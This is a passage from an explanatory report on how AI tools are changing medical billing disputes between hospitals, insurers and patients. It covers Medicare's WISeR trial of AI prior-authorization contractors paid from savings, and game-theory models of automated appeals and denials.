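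Comparing lab results would be an easier check. If mothers' blood counts were the same in 2022 and 2025 while anemia codes tripled, the patients had not become sicker. Independent reviewers would still have to decide whether those blood counts justified the diagnosis.

To find out whether AI was responsible, researchers would also need the software's logs of which diagnoses it suggested and which ones a doctor accepted. A hospital could introduce the tool in randomly chosen departments first and compare them with the rest. For ambient scribes, Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the recording of a visit with the signed note. An insurer can ask for charts when it audits a claim, but the hospital and its vendor control the recordings and logs.

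### How insurers have responded

Insurers began reducing payments before this evidence appeared. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025, Cigna began automatically lowering many claims for the two highest levels of office visit by one level, unless the records clearly support the higher one. Aetna's Medicaid plan in Kentucky has a similar program, and Ericson describes an Aetna policy that reduces what its Medicare Advantage plans pay for some hospital stays based on severity.

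This practice, called downcoding, is a partial denial. For example, a doctor bills for a level-four visit, the insurer pays for level three, and the doctor has to send records to get the difference. The American Hospital Association says insurers often make these cuts without looking at the records, then reverse them when the provider appeals.

The sums are small enough to discourage appeals. Trilliant Health puts the price difference between neighboring visit levels at about $10 to $40. Hospitals spent an average of $57.23 per claim fighting denials in 2023, HFMA reported, citing a survey by Premier, a purchasing and consulting company, of its member hospitals. At that cost, contesting a $30 cut by hand would lose money even if the appeal succeeded. An AI tool that writes the appeal for a dollar or two could make such appeals worthwhile.

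Insurers have more power than hospitals over the rules. Ericson says most network contracts let the insurer change its policies by sending a notice, and a hospital that doesn't respond has accepted the change. Dai and colleagues expect insurers to also lower their base rates when contracts come up for renewal. A hospital that adopts AI late could then miss the early gains and still receive the lower rates.

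Insurers have publicly linked their response to providers' coding. Centene and Elevance have complained of "aggressive coding," according to Becker's *Where payers stand in the 'AI arms race' with providers*, and UnitedHealthcare's chief executive has told investors that hospitals are billing for more services per visit. But it is hard to say which side started the escalation. Cigna was using PxDx to deny claims in bulk by 2022, before most hospitals had AI scribes, and a program that lowers codes automatically may be as simple a set of rules as PxDx.

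### Workload and expected savings

Hospitals say insurers' use of AI came first. Greg Hoffman, the chief financial officer of Providence, a large nonprofit health system, told Healthcare Dive in 2024 that initial denials and underpayments had risen by more than 50% in two years as insurers adopted AI. He said the number of times staff had to handle each claim also rose by over 50%, because doctors had to send more documents.

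Providence estimated that building its own technology would take two to three years. In January 2024, it instead signed a ten-year contract with R1, which manages hospital billing, partly to get equivalent tools. This is the clearest example of a provider adapting to insurers' automation. However, Hoffman did not say how he knew that AI had caused the denials, and insurers may have tightened their policies for other reasons in the same two years.

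National figures show a much smaller change, at least recently. Kodiak Solutions, a company that tracks hospital billing, found that insurers initially denied 11.65% of claims in the first 11 months of 2025, up from 11.41% in 2024, according to HFMA. Denials related to prior authorization rose from 1.46% to 1.56%. This comparison would not show a sharp increase before 2024 or extra work on claims that insurers eventually paid.

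In Premier's survey, which covers the earlier period, the average cost of fighting a denial rose from $43.84 per claim in 2022 to $57.23 in 2023, and providers' total cost of getting claims settled rose from $19.7 billion to $25.7 billion. Both increases are about 30%, so the total rose because each claim cost more, not because there were more claims. Labor made up 90% of the expense, so higher wages may explain some of the increase, along with any extra work that insurers' AI caused.

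Much of the work of disputing denials ends with the insurer paying. Cleveland Clinic's chief financial officer told Becker's that insurers initially deny more than 15% of its claims, but under 2% remain denied after appeals. He called the effort unsustainable for both sides.

AI could make that effort cheaper. UnitedHealth Group expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA Healthcare expects to save about $400 million, partly by automating billing and payment. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* cites Reuters for both forecasts. The forecasts cover many uses of AI, so they do not measure what either company gains from disputes over claims.

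Still, the forecasts show why more activity need not raise administrative costs. If a hospital handles a claim six times at $5 each, it spends $30. If software increases that to nine times but cuts the cost to $2 each, the hospital spends $18. Escalation would make both sides worse off only if the number of steps grew faster than the cost of each one fell, or if both sides kept buying better tools just to keep up with each other. Economic models suggest the latter can happen without changing who wins.

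### Similar surges in requests to governments

Public agencies have also reported that AI is increasing their workload. For *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) searched 12 countries for services where AI might have caused a surge in the number or complexity of requests. They found 84 cases, including court claims, benefit applications and requests for official records. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, had a 55% rise in cases in 2025 and blamed it largely on AI. Some submissions ran to over 4,000 pages.

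Government officials named AI as a cause in 58 of the cases, and other sources, such as news outlets or professional journals, did so in the remaining 26. Schmitz and colleagues included a case only if somebody had publicly blamed AI, so the collection can't show how common such surges are. They make no causal claim, and point out that some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

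Their evidence has much the same weakness as the Blue Cross studies, because nobody observed how many requests AI had written. The officials could at least read the requests. In 87% of cases, the suspected cause was that LLMs made it easy to write legally sophisticated documents. Staff can often recognize such documents, whereas a billing code looks the same whether a person or a machine chose it.

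Schmitz and colleagues think the risk is highest for services that offer people money but used to deter them with complicated procedures. Insurance appeals fit that description well, since patients contest so few denials. Yet official counts through 2024 show no clear surge in appeals.

Governments responded in just over half of the cases, mostly in small ways. In 21 cases (25%) they introduced their own AI tools, for example to detect fake medical certificates. In 14 cases (17%) they made requests harder to submit. Australia has considered bringing back fees for records requests. Claimable's chief executive says some insurers are introducing similar charges for contesting denials. Schmitz and colleagues found that such barriers work quickly, but warn that they deter poorer and more vulnerable people most, including those with valid claims.

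## Medicare's trial of AI review paid by savings

In January 2026, CMS began a trial in which private companies use AI to review requests for care in traditional Medicare and earn a share of the savings from denials. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is planned to run through 2031. Its payment formula is public, and a lawsuit has revealed many of its internal records. Use of the covered services fell by 15–20% in the first six months, but researchers don't yet know whether the care patients missed was useful or wasteful.

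### Why CMS began requiring approval

Traditional Medicare pays providers for each service, so they earn more by delivering more. CMS has mostly tried to control this through coverage rules and by checking bills before or after payment. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, only a few services needed approval in advance, including implanted spinal stimulators and repeated ambulance rides.

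For the trial, CMS chose services that it considers prone to fraud or often of little benefit to patients. They include steroid injections into the spine for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS also cited an estimate that about 25% of American health spending is wasted. That estimate covers all care, so it doesn't show how much spending on these services is wasted.

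KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* predicts a modest effect in the first year. Skin substitutes account for most of the spending on the services in the trial and most of its growth. That growth came mainly from rising prices, which prior authorization doesn't change. CMS also changed how it pays for skin substitutes nationwide when the trial began. Yaver's *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (2026) notes that CMS announced the trial within days of celebrating private insurers' pledge to cut back on prior authorization.

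### From request to decision

A doctor in Ohio who wants to give a patient a steroid injection for back pain can request approval first, or give the injection and then bill Medicare. If she skips the request, Medicare holds her bill while the company CMS hired to do the reviews in Ohio asks for the patient's records. She has 45 days to send them and may not get paid.

If she requests approval, the contractor should answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days. After a denial, she can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to speak to a reviewer with relevant expertise. She can't appeal the denial itself, so a patient who goes without the treatment has no way to appeal. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), she would first have to give the injection, submit a bill that Medicare will deny, and appeal that second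 denial.

CMS requires a licensed clinician to review every denial and confirm that the request fails Medicare's existing coverage criteria. The guide sets no minimum time for this review. Approvals don't require this review, so software can approve a request on its own. A contractor can also dismiss a request without medical review if, for example, the patient's Medicare number is missing.

### What a contractor earns

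For each denial that stands, CMS calculates the payment like this:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is usually the average amount Medicare paid in that state over the previous year for a visit that included the service, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the percentage of 2025 claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary. The discount keeps contractors from being paid for savings Medicare was already making.

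Suppose the benchmark for the injection is $1,000 and the discount is 10%. The contractor can earn 25% of $900, or $225. It gets the full amount if it earns at least 85% of the available quality points, which depend on the accuracy and speed of its decisions. With 60–84% of the points it gets $213.75, and with fewer it gets $202.50.

| What happens to the request | What the contractor earns |
|---|---|
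| The contractor approves it | $0 |
| The contractor denies it and the doctor gives up | $225 |
| The doctor resubmits within 120 days and wins approval | $0 |
| The doctor resubmits three times within 120 days and loses each time | $225, once |
| The doctor gives the injection anyway and wins an appeal over the bill | $0, or CMS takes back the $225 |
| The doctor submits a new request after 120 days and wins approval | $225 for the original denial |

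The last row shows a weakness in the formula. Under the guide, a contractor loses the payment only if a request resubmitted within 120 days is approved or an appeal over the bill succeeds. A contractor could therefore be paid for a "saving" on care that the patient received four months late.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the formula encourages accurate decisions because a contractor is paid at most once per patient for a service and bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission. Whether this works depends on how often doctors give up. Suppose a contractor wrongly denies 100 requests and each extra review costs it $30. If doctors resubmit 80 of the requests and win them all, the contractor still profits from the wrong denials, because it earns $4,500 on the other 20 and spends $2,400 on the reviews. It would lose money if doctors resubmitted 95 and won them all.

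The quality adjustment is a weak deterrent. A contractor that fell from the top band to the bottom would lose 10% of its payments, and could make up the loss by issuing about 11% more denials that stand. CMS has stronger penalties, since it can audit contractors, withhold their payments or remove them from the trial. The companies that normally process Medicare's claims have no such financial stake in denials, because CMS pays them the cost of their reviews.

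### Delays and denials in the first months

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the trial. In September, EFF published about 1,000 pages, including contracts, status reports and complaints from providers. It published over 800 more in October, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduced them.

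The records show that CMS launched the trial before all the contractors were ready. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, told the agency that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Some features were still unfinished in April.

Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six contractors about problems. The table draws on Hanson's account of the letters.

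| State | Contractor | Problem CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | It had not sent any decision letters |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Its website for requests had missed an extended deadline |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions |
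| Oklahoma and Texas | Cohere Health and Humata Health | No letter released |

Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said it had joined the trial a month late and that its problems were technical and did not affect clinical reviews. It also said it was meeting its deadlines by the end of February. CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments.

In one status report, a request had gone unanswered for 83 days. In April, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals, which said that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Hospitals have an interest in ending the trial, but the contractors' own backlogs support their complaint. Medicare's computers add to the delay by taking 24 to 36 hours to create each request's tracking number.

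On a feedback form, providers in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited for treatment. Unhappy providers may be more likely to fill in the form, so these accounts can't show how common such cases were. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that some doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous," while federal officials said prior authorization can help reduce fraud and contain costs.

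Two contractors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF. One of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. *New Report* (Madley and Wolf, 2026) put the approval rate in Washington at 47% through March 30. By comparison, CMS denied 22.9% of requests in fiscal year 2024 for the few services that already needed approval in traditional Medicare. The services differ, and many early requests may have failed because doctors did not yet know which documents to send. Nobody has published an independent review of the denials, so it's unclear how many were wrong.

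EFF, Hanson, and Madley and Wolf give no totals for resubmissions or appeals. These totals matter because they would show how often doctors give up. CMS must collect much of this information to pay the contractors, and it could not settle their first-quarter pay until the resubmission period ended on July 28. In June, Democrats in Congress asked the agency for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

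### Palantir and the undisclosed software

Madley and Wolf, who work for an advocacy group that wants to end the trial, found in EFF's records that the data analytics company Palantir is one of four companies in the consortium behind Zyter. Some companies that applied to join the trial wrote that Aetna, Cigna, Humana and Blue Shield of California already use Palantir's products. Palantir's membership in the consortium doesn't show what its software does in Arizona or whether the software affects any decisions.

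Little is public about the other contractors' AI either. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the tools' accuracy, bias or tendency to make things up. EFF's case page describes the audit rules, contracts and applications released so far but mentions no test results. CMS was still releasing documents in the fall, so such tests may exist. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether a contractor's software is finding unsupported requests or just rejecting unfamiliar paperwork.

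### The effect on patients' care

The first study of the trial's effects appeared in *JAMA* in October. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota, Michael Barnett of Brown University and their colleagues used a national database of electronic health records to compare traditional Medicare patients' use of the covered services in the six states with use elsewhere, from the start of 2024 to June 2026. The table shows how much use in the six states differed from the level they expected based on trends in other states, as reported in the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*.

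| | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Both quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −21% | −9% | −15% |
| Other covered services studied | −21% | −18% | About −20% |

The researchers also looked at services that CMS had planned to include in the trial but never did. Use of those services did not change significantly, so some other trend in the six states is unlikely to have caused the drop.

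The effect on injections weakened quickly, possibly because contractors cleared their backlogs or doctors learned what to submit. In Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Barnett worries that prior authorization might create a lot of work while changing little about who gets care.

Postponed care could also explain part of the recovery. Suppose doctors normally give 1,000 injections a quarter, but gave 790 in the first quarter and 910 in the second. If 50 of those 910 had been delayed from the first quarter, only 860 were for needs that arose in the second, which is 14% below normal rather than 9%.

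Neprash said the study can't answer the key question of whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. To find out, researchers could follow patients whose requests were denied and compare their pain, use of painkillers and later surgery with those of similar patients in other states. The study also did not measure savings, which would have to be large enough to cover the contractors' share and the extra work for doctors.

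### What six states can show about AI review

The trial introduced prior authorization, AI review and payment by savings at once, so a comparison with other states measures only their combined effect. If the same services had required approval from human reviewers paid a fixed fee, their use might have fallen just as much, because some doctors would have avoided the paperwork.

If Innovaccer approved every request in Ohio at first, as it said it would, a drop in injections there during that period would be due to paperwork and delays, not AI or denials. The published summaries combine all six states, so they don't show whether this happened. Comparing contractors with each other is less useful than looking at Ohio alone, because each works in a different state with different doctors and patients.

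CMS could separate the effects by randomly assigning doctors within a state to one of three groups:

- Human reviewers decide requests for a fixed fee.
- Human reviewers use an AI tool and receive the same fixed fee.
- Human reviewers use the same AI tool, and their company earns a share of the savings.

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the AI, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the payment rule. Independent physicians would also need to check a random sample of each group's decisions, including approvals, which the federal inspector general's review of Medicare Advantage left out. Otherwise, a group that denied more requests might look better only because it saved more money.

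A rule change will complicate later comparisons. Since July 2026, contractors have been able to exempt doctors from routine review if they have submitted at least ten requests and won approval for at least 90% of them. Contractors can lower the 90% threshold but not raise it. Exemptions spare these doctors paperwork, but figures for the six states now include doctors who no longer face routine review.

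### Attempts to end the trial

In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the document launching the trial "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some Medicare claims to the contractors. It found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress before the trial took effect. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up a resolution to repeal it.

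Some Republicans have also opposed the trial. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left the trial running. The stopgap expires on December 11, 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, so lawmakers could try again to cut off funding in the next spending bill.

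If the trial survives, CMS may expand it. In a June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained, the agency considered adding air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans. Contractors would have to decide quickly on some of these services, and a delay like those of early 2026 could do much more harm than a delayed back injection does.

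## Economic models of two automated opponents

Few insurers and providers have automated enough for billing data to show how disputes between them would turn out. Economists have long modeled how two sides spend money to win a lawsuit, and the situation is similar enough for their models to give some idea. In the first model below, a hospital and an insurer each decide how hard to fight over a claim. In the second, a patient decides whether to contest a denial, and the insurer anticipates that choice when deciding whether to deny the claim. The dollar amounts are only illustrative.

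### A contest over one claim

Suppose a hospital and an insurer disagree over a claim worth *V* dollars. The hospital puts in *x* units of effort, which might be pages of argument and evidence, and the insurer puts in *y*. The hospital's chance of winning is its share of the total:

hospital's chance = *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*)

Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who studied it in 1980. Katz's *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* derives the same formula for a lawsuit with evenly balanced merits, under particular assumptions about how arguments sway a judge.

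In this simplified model, the claim is worth the same to both sides, each side pays its own costs, nobody settles, and the claim's merits don't matter yet. Each side correctly predicts the other's effort and chooses the effort that earns it the most money. A unit of effort costs the hospital *c* and the insurer *k*.

The hospital's expected profit is *V* × *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*) − *cx*. It adds effort until the next unit would cost as much as it brings in, and the insurer does the same:

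- Hospital: *Vy* ÷ (*x* + *y*)² = *c*
- Insurer: *Vx* ÷ (*x* + *y*)² = *k*

Multiplying the first equation by *x* and the second by *y* makes the left sides identical, so *cx* = *ky*. Both sides therefore spend the same amount, even if their unit costs differ. The hospital wins with probability *k* ÷ (*c* + *k*), and each side spends *V* times the hospital's chance of winning times the insurer's chance of winning. With equal unit costs, that is *V*/4 each. The table shows the results for a $1,000 claim. Expected profit is what a side wins on average, minus what it spends.

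| | Hospital wins | Each side spends | Hospital's expected profit | Insurer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has AI | 50% | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| AI halves both sides' unit costs | 50% | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| AI halves only the hospital's | 67% | $222 | $444 | $111 |
| AI halves only the insurer's | 33% | $222 | $111 | $444 |

When both costs halve, each side does twice as much work for the same money and wins as often as before. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, predict much the same for lawyers. They cite discovery as a precedent, because computers made documents easier to search but also gave each side far more to request and hand over. Fortune 200 companies' average litigation costs in larger cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the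 evidence is too limited to show how much of the increase digitization caused.

In the formula, doubling the hospital's unit cost improves the insurer's odds exactly as much as halving the insurer's own. An insurer could raise the hospital's costs by asking for more records, as lawyers try to do to the other side in discovery. This would have little effect if the hospital's software could find and send the records in seconds.

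### Why both sides would buy the software

The table also shows why neither side can safely ignore AI. If the hospital adopts AI first, its expected profit on the claim rises by $194, while the insurer's falls to $111. The insurer can get back to $250 by adopting AI too, a gain of $139.

If the software costs less than $139 per disputed claim, each side is better off buying it no matter what the other does. Both buy it, the odds return to 50–50, and each is worse off by the price of the software than if neither had bought it, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Between $139 and $194, only one side buys the software, and it keeps the advantage. Above $194, neither side buys.

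The contest therefore escalates and ends in stalemate when the tools are cheap and equally good. The $500 that the two sides still spend on a $1,000 claim may be a larger waste than the price of the software, since an AI-written letter can cost a dollar or two.

This applies only to claims that the two sides dispute. Insurers approve most requests, and both sides want the paperwork for those to be quick. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that AI can reduce waste by lowering the cost of coordination between insurers and providers, which is plausible for such requests. But health system leaders and others at a January 2026 workshop run by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a research organization, said they were seeing more transactions and higher costs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI speeds up prior auth, coding while driving higher costs*. These are participants'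 impressions, and they don't separate disputed claims from routine ones.

The unchanged odds also depend on the formula. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) lists three principles that only contests of this type satisfy, one of which is that multiplying everyone's effort by the same number doesn't change each side's chance of winning. Real reviewers may not follow that rule. In Katz's more general model, a fall in both sides' costs helps the side whose extra arguments lose their value more slowly. That could be the insurer, if it keeps finding clauses in its policies after the hospital has run out of relevant facts in a patient's chart, or it could be the hospital, if the insurer runs out first.

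Patients often start at a disadvantage. If a unit of effort costs a sick patient three times what it costs the insurer, she wins 25% of the time and each side spends $188. If AI lowers her cost to match the insurer's, the dispute becomes fairer because she wins half the time, but each side now spends $250.

Katz found that, in general, the stronger side does more when the weaker side does more, but the weaker side cuts back when the stronger side does more. Appeal tools are thus more likely to provoke insurers when used by patients than when used by a hospital that already wins most of its disputes. Katz also showed that having more at stake works like having lower costs. An insurer that expects to meet the same argument in a thousand other cases has more reason to fight than a patient with one bill.

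### When extra effort makes decisions more accurate

So far the better case has had no advantage. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, let the outcome depend on both effort and the defendant's true fault. In the simplest version of this idea, *F* is the strength of the hospital's case, from 0 to 1:

hospital's chance = *Fx* ÷ (*Fx* + (1 − *F*)*y*)

With equal unit costs, the hospital's chance of winning is *F*, and each side spends *F*(1 − *F*)*V*. A strong claim (*F* = 0.8) wins 80% of the time, and each side spends $160 on it, compared with $250 when *F* = 0.5. If both sides' unit costs halve, these figures still don't change, so each side does twice as much work for the same money and decisions are no more accurate.

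Halving one side's costs changes which mistakes reviewers make. For example, if 50 of 100 claims are valid (*F* = 0.8), 50 are invalid (*F* = 0.2), and both sides have equal costs, reviewers decide 80 correctly, wrongly refuse 10 and wrongly pay 10. If only the hospital's cost halves, valid claims win 89% of the time and invalid ones 33%. Reviewers then wrongly refuse about 6 claims and wrongly pay about 17, so they decide only 78 correctly. If only the insurer's cost halves, they wrongly refuse about 17 and wrongly pay about 6.

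More effort by both sides can improve accuracy if it helps the side that is right more and the file contained little evidence beforehand. Suppose both sides put in the same effort, but each unit counts four times as much for the side that is right because true facts are easier to document. Luck has a fixed weight of five units, split evenly between the sides. Reviewers then decide correctly 65% of the time when each side puts in one unit of effort, and 70% when each puts in two. Going from ten units to twenty raises accuracy only from 77% to 79%, and no amount of effort can raise it above 80%. If both sides' effort counted equally, accuracy would stay at 50% however much they wrote.

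AI that attaches a missing therapist's note is like the first doubling, and it could still do a lot of good because missing information causes many denials. AI that turns a five-page letter into a 23-page one may be more like the last doubling.

### The choice to appeal

Most patients who receive a denial never enter a contest at all. A patient who cares only about money will appeal if

her estimate of the chance of winning × value of the claim > cost of appealing

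AI lowers the cost on the right. It could also raise the estimate on the left by telling patients that appeals often succeed.

An insurer that wrongly denies 100 claims of $1,000 each withholds $100,000. The official counts for Medicare Advantage suggest an appeal rate of about 12% and an overturn rate of about 80%. At those rates, appeals would reverse 9.6 of the denials and the insurer would keep $90,400. If patients appealed 80% of the denials and won at the same rate, appeals would reverse 64 and the insurer would keep $36,000.

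A reversal may cost the insurer less than the full $1,000 assumed here, because a patient who wins after leaving the nursing home can't use the days she missed. But the overturn rate for wrongful denials may be higher than 80%, as it was in the federal inspector general's sample. Even if every appeal succeeded, the insurer would keep $88,000 at a 12% appeal rate, so the number of appeals matters more than the overturn rate.

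Denying claims and answering appeals also cost money. Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal, *o* the share of those appeals that succeed, *h* the cost of handling an appeal, and *d* the extra cost of denying a claim instead of approving it. The insurer's average gain from a wrongful denial is

*V*(1 − *a* × *o*) − *a* × *h* − *d*

The table assumes that denying a claim costs $50 in staff time and handling an appeal costs $100, and that AI cuts these costs to $5 and $10. It also assumes that 80% of appeals succeed in every scenario.

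| | Gain from wrongly denying a $1,000 claim | Gain from wrongly denying a $100 claim |
|---|---|---|
| 12% appeal, and the insurer relies on staff | $842 | $28 |
| 80% appeal, and the insurer relies on staff | $230 | −$94 |
| 80% appeal, and the insurer uses AI | $347 | $23 |

Cheap appeals deter the insurer from denying the $100 claim until it automates, which makes denial profitable again. At an 80% appeal rate, wrongful denials lose money on claims under $361 if staff handle everything, but only on claims under $36 if the insurer uses AI. Claimable's chief executive expects enough appeals to make denials too expensive, and in this model he is right about small claims if insurers' own costs stay high. Denying the $1,000 claim is profitable in all three rows, so the additional appeals recover money for patients but don't stop the denials.

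A large enough penalty for each reversal would make wrongful denials unprofitable. If 80% of patients appeal and staff handle the appeals, the insurer stops gaining from wrongly denying a $1,000 claim once the penalty reaches about $360. If only 12% appeal, the penalty would have to be almost $8,800, because so few wrongful denials are reversed. Cheap appeals combined with a modest penalty could therefore remove the insurer's gain, though neither would do so alone.

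When appeals cost less, people also file weaker ones. Suppose the insurer correctly denies 100 other claims of $1,000, and each has a 10% chance of winning on appeal by mistake. An appeal is then worth $100 on average, so nobody files one if the effort costs $150, but everyone does if it costs $2. At $2, the insurer has to answer 100 more appeals and pay for about ten claims that it should not cover. These appeals do not deter wrongful denials, because the original denials were correct.

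### Appeals that work without being filed

*The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) gives the most optimistic account of cheap appeals. In its basic model, a decision-maker wants something other than the correct result but also wants to avoid being reversed. Anyone unhappy with the decision can pay to appeal to a higher authority, which always decides correctly.

Suppose a patient should get 20 days of rehabilitation, and an appeal is worth the trouble and expense only if it would gain her more than three days. An insurer that acts like Shavell's decision-maker would approve 17 days, just enough to keep her from appealing. If AI lowers her threshold to half a day, the insurer approves 19.5 days. She gets two and a half more days, even though she doesn't appeal in either case. The number of appeals is therefore a poor measure of how well the possibility of appeal deters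 bad decisions.

Shavell then relaxed his assumptions, and several of his extensions fit health insurance better. If the decision-maker can't tell who will appeal, some appeals do occur. Penalties for reversal then start to matter, bringing decisions closer to the correct answer. But the appeals may cost more than they are worth, because people deciding whether to appeal consider only their own costs and benefits.

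With several levels of appeal, the first decision can differ from what the top reviewer would want by as much as the combined cost of all the levels. A chatbot that writes the first appeal letter for free would do less good if the patient still needed a lawyer to get past the reviewers in between. Because only patients can appeal, the threat of an appeal corrects only decisions that are too strict, and wrongful approvals go unchallenged.

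Shavell compares appeals with random checks, which cost money even when every decision is correct. Appeals have the advantage of using what patients already know about their own cases. That advantage shrinks if the patients with the strongest cases are too ill or too poorly informed to appeal, and random checks would still catch some of the wrong decisions in those cases.

### Paperwork as a filter

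Making paperwork easier may also remove a useful way to ration care. In *Strategic sorting*, Zeckhauser (2020) argues that ordeals, burdens such as waiting time that benefit nobody directly, can still ration subsidized care because the people most willing to put up with them are those who expect to gain the most.

Suppose 100 patients could request a scan that costs their plan $300. The scan is worth $500 to half of them and $20 to the rest. If each request takes $60 of effort, and whoever makes it weighs that effort against the patient's benefit, only the first half ask. The plan spends $15,000 on scans worth $25,000, and the paperwork costs $3,000. If AI cuts the effort to $2 per request, everyone asks, and the plan spends $30,000 on scans worth $26,000. Paperwork costs fall by $2,800, but the extra scans cost $14,000 more than they are worth.

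The argument fails if the burden falls hardest on the patients who most need care. In *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets*, Shepard and Wagner (2025) contrast the argument with the concern that paperwork keeps many people from getting help meant for them. In the example, if half of the patients who most need the scan attend small clinics where a request takes $600 of effort, those patients go without it. Prior authorization also filters poorly because clinic staff do the work while the patient gets the benefit. A clinic may skip requests for care that pays it little, even if the care is valuable. Researchers need natural experiments to measure how large these effects are.

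Effort can also carry information. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where workers apply for one-off coding jobs with short written proposals. Before LLMs, a proposal tailored to the job showed that the worker had made an effort, and such workers were more likely to finish the job. Improving a proposal's tailoring by one standard deviation raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. After LLMs spread, employers valued tailoring far less, and it no longer predicted who would finish.

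Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. An insurer that treats a long, careful letter as a sign of a deserving patient could make similar mistakes. But insurers have better information than those employers did. A scan or a blood test can often settle whether a patient meets a coverage rule, whereas workers' visible characteristics on Freelancer.com explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

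Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, modeled what an employer should do in this position. As applicants differ more in how well they can polish what they report, the employer's best rule comes closer to ignoring those reports and relying on qualifications and work history. They also proposed a second track that admits applicants with strong records directly and gives some of the others a chance to make their case.

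An insurer could adapt this by automatically approving requests when test results meet the criteria, and accepting written arguments or a call with the doctor for the rest. Automatic approval would favor patients who see doctors often and have complete records. It would also depend on AI not inflating those records, which the dispute over coding puts in doubt.

### Does AI change behavior if incentives stay the same?

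Ercole (2026) claims more broadly, in *Incentives, Equilibria, and the Limits of Healthcare AI*, that AI which only saves effort or makes things more visible generally leaves the stable pattern of behavior in place. His example is hospital wards, not insurance claims. Each ward can report its free beds or hide them. Reporting helps the whole hospital but brings the ward more patients and work, so a ward does best by hiding its beds if the other wards hide theirs.

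Ercole considers three kinds of AI. The first saves effort, for instance by drafting discharge summaries. If it makes reporting and hiding a free bed easier by the same amount, hiding is still the better choice for a ward. The second makes hidden beds easier to spot, which changes a ward's choice only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the advantage of hiding. The third changes who bears the burden, for example by committing extra staff in advance to any ward that reports a free bed. Reporting can then become the better choice without any monitoring.

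In the contest model, his claim about effort holds only when both sides' costs fall equally. Even then, it holds only for spending and the odds of winning, while the amount of work doubles. When only one side's costs fall, the odds change even though the rules and payments stay the same.

The appeal model departs further from Ercole's claim. An AI letter writer lowers the cost of appealing but not of giving up, so it can lead patients to appeal when they would otherwise have given up. If enough patients do so, the insurer loses money by wrongly denying small claims. Ercole's equations allow for this, since he makes an exception for AI that lowers the cost of one choice much more than the other. Appeal tools fit that exception, so whether his conclusion applies to them depends on whose costs fall and for which choice.

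His point about visibility is stronger. Publishing how often appeals overturn an insurer's denials would make wrongful denials easier to see. In the appeal model, this would deter wrongful denials only if customers, regulators or courts then imposed a large enough cost on the insurer.

### Shared rules, shared vendors and fees for the loser

Both sides would spend less if effort had less effect on who wins. Economists model this by raising each side's effort to a power below one. With a power of one half, each side spends $125 on an evenly balanced $1,000 claim instead of $250, and a hospital with half the insurer's unit costs wins 59% of the time instead of 67%.

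Clear, shared decision rules could have this effect, because extra pages of argument can't change whether a patient has had the required X-ray. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) identifies inconsistent requirements across health plans as a source of the burden, and argues that AI will reduce waste only if the process is redesigned. A proposal in AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, would make insurers define exactly what data they need to pay a claim and request all of it once, at the start. Insurers could agree on a single industry standard or each write their own. Either approach would limit an insurer's ability to raise providers' costs with repeated requests, but wouldn't settle cases that depend on judgment, such as whether a frail patient can manage at home. A bad rule would also produce the same mistake everywhere it was used.

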